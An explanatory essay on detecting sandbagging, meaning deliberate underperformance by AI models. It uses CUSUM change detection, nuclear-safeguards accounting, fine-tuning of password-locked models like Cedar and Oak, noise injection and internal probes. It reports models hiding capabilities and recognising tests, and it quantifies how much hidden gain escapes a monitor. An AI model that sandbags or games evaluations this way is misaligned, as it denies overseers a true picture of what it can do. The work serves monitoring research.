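Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance, and the clearest cases come from situations researchers set up to provoke it. Quartz describes a model that worked through its options and then answered six of ten questions wrong to look less capable. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) told Mistral Large to do its best on school mathematics problems, but let it read a developer's note saying that it would not be deployed if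 it did too well. It underperformed without being told to. These cases show that models can sandbag, but not how often they do so in ordinary evaluations. Taylor and colleagues think that today's models probably could not do it undetectably without special training.

### What hiding does to an alarm

In the running example, a jump raises the pass rate on 100 daily items from 20% to 24%, or one standard error. Suppose the system recognises 60% of the items as a test and does no better on those than before. The score then rises by only 1.6 points, 40% of the real gain. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, Siegmund's formula gives these delays:

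| Share of the gain shown | Pass rate on the probes | Average days to alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 24% | 10 |
| 80% | 23.2% | 15 |
| 60% | 22.4% | 26 |
| 40% | 21.6% | 60 |
| 20% | 20.8% | 199 |
| 0% | 20% | 938 |

The delay grows so fast because CUSUM subtracts half the expected jump every day. Once the system shows less than half its gain, the sum falls on average and reaches the threshold only through a run of scores that are high by chance.

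Tuning the CUSUM to the smaller shift (k = 0.2, with h at about 9.8 to keep the same false-alarm rate) would only cut the detection time from 60 days to 42. The evaluator would need about 625 items a day to get it back to 10 days.

If the system hides its entire capability gain, neither remedy works. The scores have the same distribution before and after the jump, so every likelihood ratio is 1, and Shiryaev's rule and the betting methods can't detect the jump any better than CUSUM can. Alarms still occur every 938 days on average, but their timing is unrelated to the jump.

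Hiding an old ability is harder than hiding a new one. If the system starts to underperform on items it used to pass, its score falls, and a second CUSUM set to detect decreases would flag a 4-point drop in about 10 days. To avoid detection, the system has to hide only the new gain and keep making the same mistakes as before.

### Detectors built for an opponent

Most change-detection theory assumes the change is accidental. Some research on computer networks instead assumes an attacker who knows the detector's false-alarm rate and keeps the change small enough to stay hidden for a long time. Better tuning soon stops helping against such an attacker. If the system in the example showed only a tenth of its gain, even a CUSUM designed for exactly that shift would need about 235 days to detect it at the same false-alarm rate. Developers can make it harder for a system to work out how small a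 change would stay hidden by denying it access to the baseline, the threshold and the running sum, and by keeping them out of its training data.

Georgios Fellouris, Erhan Bayraktar and Lifeng Lai have studied a different threat, in which the opponent controls some of the sensors. They judge a detector by its delay and false alarms when the compromised sensors behave as badly as possible. Suppose a monitor has three signals and at most one is compromised. If the alarm requires two of them to agree, the compromised signal can't raise a false alarm alone or block a true one. This protection requires signals that one system can't control together, so it doesn't cover 50 skill scores from the same system, which could distort them all.

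Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem for decades. At a plant that handles plutonium, the accounts give a figure for material unaccounted for:

opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory.

The result would be zero if measurements were perfect and nothing was lost. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses 8 kilograms of plutonium as the amount from which someone might make a bomb, and its inspectors have to consider both sudden theft of that amount and slow diversion over a year.

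Suppose a plant calculates this figure every month, with a standard error of 2 kilograms and independent errors from month to month. If someone takes 8 kilograms in one month, the figure moves by four standard errors, and an alarm set at three would catch the theft 84% of the time. If they take the same amount evenly over a year, each monthly figure moves by a third of a standard error, and the alarm would catch the theft less than 5% of the time.

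By the 1980s, safeguards researchers were applying Page's test, the original CUSUM, to such series. In this example, with k = 0.5 and one false alarm every 20 years, Page's test would take 43 months on average to detect the slow diversion. Testing the total for the whole year works better. The diversion is then 8 kilograms and the error 6.9 kilograms, so a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect it 31% of the time. Real plants can do better still when most of the error comes from measuring the inventory, because each month's closing inventory is also the next month's opening inventory and those errors cancel in the total.

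Rudolf Avenhaus and John Jaech proved in 1981 that the yearly total is the best test if the thief chooses the schedule and inspectors care only about catching the theft by the end of the year. If inspectors also want to catch it early, they need a sequential test too. An AI evaluator has the same reason to keep comparing scores with the last full evaluation while also running CUSUM.

Unlike stolen plutonium, which leaves a gap in the accounts, a hidden ability does not show up as a gap in the scores. Nuclear inspectors guard against false accounts by remeasuring a random sample of items themselves. An AI evaluator could likewise pick skills at random and test them with a stronger method that the system cannot easily resist. If each round covered 50 skills, at five a week and in a new random order, a hidden gain would go untested for about six weeks on average.

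### Training a copy to perform

The best-tested stronger method is fine-tuning. Researchers usually try it on password-locked models, which are trained to perform badly unless the prompt contains a secret trigger. Researchers can measure a model's true ability with the trigger, then check how much of it fine-tuning recovers without the trigger. Tice and colleagues note that earlier work had recovered the locked abilities by fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations of the task.

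Taylor and colleagues made the problem harder by turning it into a contest. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to find out which were sandbagging and on which tests, without knowing how the red team had made them. Two of the five were sandbaggers, both built from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters:

- **Cedar** imitated a much weaker model on many kinds of task unless it received its password.
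- **Oak** underperformed only on hacking puzzles, and only when the list of available tools had its usual formatting.

The other three were benign but had features that might arouse suspicion. Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning, and Baobab overused double negatives. Yew was a small model padded to look larger.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three benign models and judged only Cedar, which was hiding its capabilities, fit to deploy. Cedar had learned from a real weaker model, so its mistakes looked natural. Changing the prompt did not help either, because some benign models improved more than Cedar did.

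In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 hours and could train the models. For each test, it trained the model repeatedly on one successful transcript from a stronger model and kept the version that scored highest. Cedar's scores rose so much that the team correctly changed its verdict on Cedar, and the team also cleared Maple. It still got the other three wrong, partly because it ran out of time to train Yew or to try the method on the hacking puzzles. When the researchers later tried it on those puzzles, Oak's score rose by about 35 points.

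One demonstration therefore recovered the hidden ability of both sandbaggers. But with two successes, the true success rate could be as low as 22% at 95% confidence, and that assumes the results were independent, although the two models shared a base model. The method also overstated how much Oak was hiding, because it raised Oak's score by more than the 13 points that Oak's password did. Training improved some benign models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing underperformance may be easier than detecting it, and recommend that developers routinely remove it.

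That ambiguity is acceptable in a capability monitor, because its purpose is to measure what the system can do, not to explain why the system failed to show it. The monitor can also use a series of earlier checkpoints, which the blue team lacked. Suppose the untrained system normally scores 20%, and a fresh copy trained each week on the same demonstration scores 30%. The benign 10-point gain becomes part of the baseline. If a jump then raises the trained copy's score to 34% while the untrained system stays at 20%, a CUSUM with 700 items a week would raise an alarm after two or three weeks. This assumes that training exposes the whole gain and adds little noise.

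The demonstrations have to match the skill if the model is hiding only that skill. Training Cedar on a science question raised its score on the hacking puzzles by 17 points, because Cedar was hiding its ability everywhere. Oak, which hid only one skill, showed almost no transfer. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests recovered no hidden ability from either, though it had worked on some earlier password-locked models.

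For open-ended work such as research, people may not be able to write good example answers. Reinforcement learning needs only a way to judge the results, but it can't reward an ability that the system never displays during training. A system that understood its situation might also perform well whenever it thought it was being trained and keep underperforming elsewhere. Password-locked models have no goals that would lead them to resist training, so they may be easier to unlock than a system that underperforms on purpose.

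Fine-tuning also requires access to the weights, which few outsiders have. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements that OpenAI signed with four independent assessors in November, but argues that they provide less than the employee-level access its chief executive had promised. If a developer trains the copies itself, the outside body could at least choose the skills and supply secret demonstrations.

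### Noise, realism and internal signals

Adding random noise to a model's weights needs no demonstrations. Noise normally makes a model worse, but if underperformance depends on a fragile mechanism, a little noise may break that mechanism before it damages the underlying ability. Tice and colleagues tried about 100 noise levels with five random seeds each and divided the best score by the score without noise. This ratio was close to 1 for ordinary models, 3.1 for a password-locked model tested on hazardous knowledge, and between about 1.2 and 10 for models told to do badly. Mistral Large's ratio was 1.5 after it had read the developer's note, compared with 1.1 when the note instead penalised poor results. A classifier using only the ratio separated sandbagging from ordinary models with 96.2% accuracy, including on models it had not seen in training.

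The effect almost disappeared in the auditing games. The ratio averaged 1.09 on tasks where Cedar and Oak were sandbagging, compared with 1.04 where models were performing well, and individual results varied by more than this difference. Taylor and colleagues had found ratios of about 2 in models that were simply told to underperform, so the method may work mainly on shallow forms of sandbagging.

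Small probe sets are also a problem because the method keeps the best of many scores. Suppose 100 of the noise settings leave a model's 20% pass rate unchanged, and each is tested on 100 fresh items. The best score would still be about 30% by chance, a ratio of 1.5. An evaluator would have to retest the best setting on new items before trusting its score.

Realistic test items are meant to make it harder for a model to recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added realism measures to a tool in which one model audits another in invented scenarios. In later work on such audits, Anthropic gave the auditing model ready-made resources so it did not have to invent every system prompt, tool and codebase. The audits' win rate in realism comparisons rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate at which the tested models cheated did not change significantly. Either evaluation awareness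 had not been affecting that rate much, or the audits were still too easy to recognise.

Drawing probes at random from a large bank and mixing them with ordinary work makes it harder for a system to recognise them by memory or by timing. The evaluator can also run the same kind of item with and without an explicit statement that it is a test. A real ability should not depend on that statement, so a lasting gap would be a warning sign. However, to detect a gap as small as 4 points 95% of the time with 5% false alarms, the evaluator needs about 2,300 items in each version. None of these methods helps with a system like Cedar, which underperformed by default, whether or not anything looked like a test.

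Some signals are harder for a system to control than its answers. The blue team trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to tell honest from dishonest statements. Probe readings were clearly raised on Cedar across many tests, which was more useful evidence than any transcript provided. But the double negatives in Baobab and Oak also raised the readings, and Oak's readings were no higher when it was sandbagging than when it was not. The team did not trust the probes enough to act on them. Recording the same readings for months would at least show what was normal for the system being monitored.

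Held-out loss does not depend on which answer a system chooses to give, but it is a poor measure of any single skill or of gains from reinforcement learning. Deliberate training could also distort it. The red team trained Cedar to copy the weaker model's whole probability distribution, partly on web text, so without the password its loss on such text was probably higher than its real ability would suggest. A developer could do the same to mislead an auditor. It is less clear that a system could do this by itself, so it is reasonable to fine-tune a copy of the system when loss falls but probe scores stay flat without explanation.

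### When the hiding stops

If a system that has been hiding a 4-point gain suddenly shows all of it, its score jumps from 20% to 24%, and CUSUM raises an alarm about 10 days later. The alarm is useful, but the estimated date is when the system stopped hiding the gain. The same pattern appears when evaluators improve a prompt or when an update makes the system less likely to recognise its tests.

The mistake matters most for a rollback, because a developer who restored a checkpoint from just before the apparent jump could bring back a system that already had the ability. Before the developer chooses a checkpoint, the evaluator should fine-tune copies of older ones on the same demonstration and see which can perform the task. If the system gained the ability once and never lost it, each test can halve the number of checkpoints left to search, so about ten tests would find where it first appeared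 among the 880 checkpoints that accumulate in six months.
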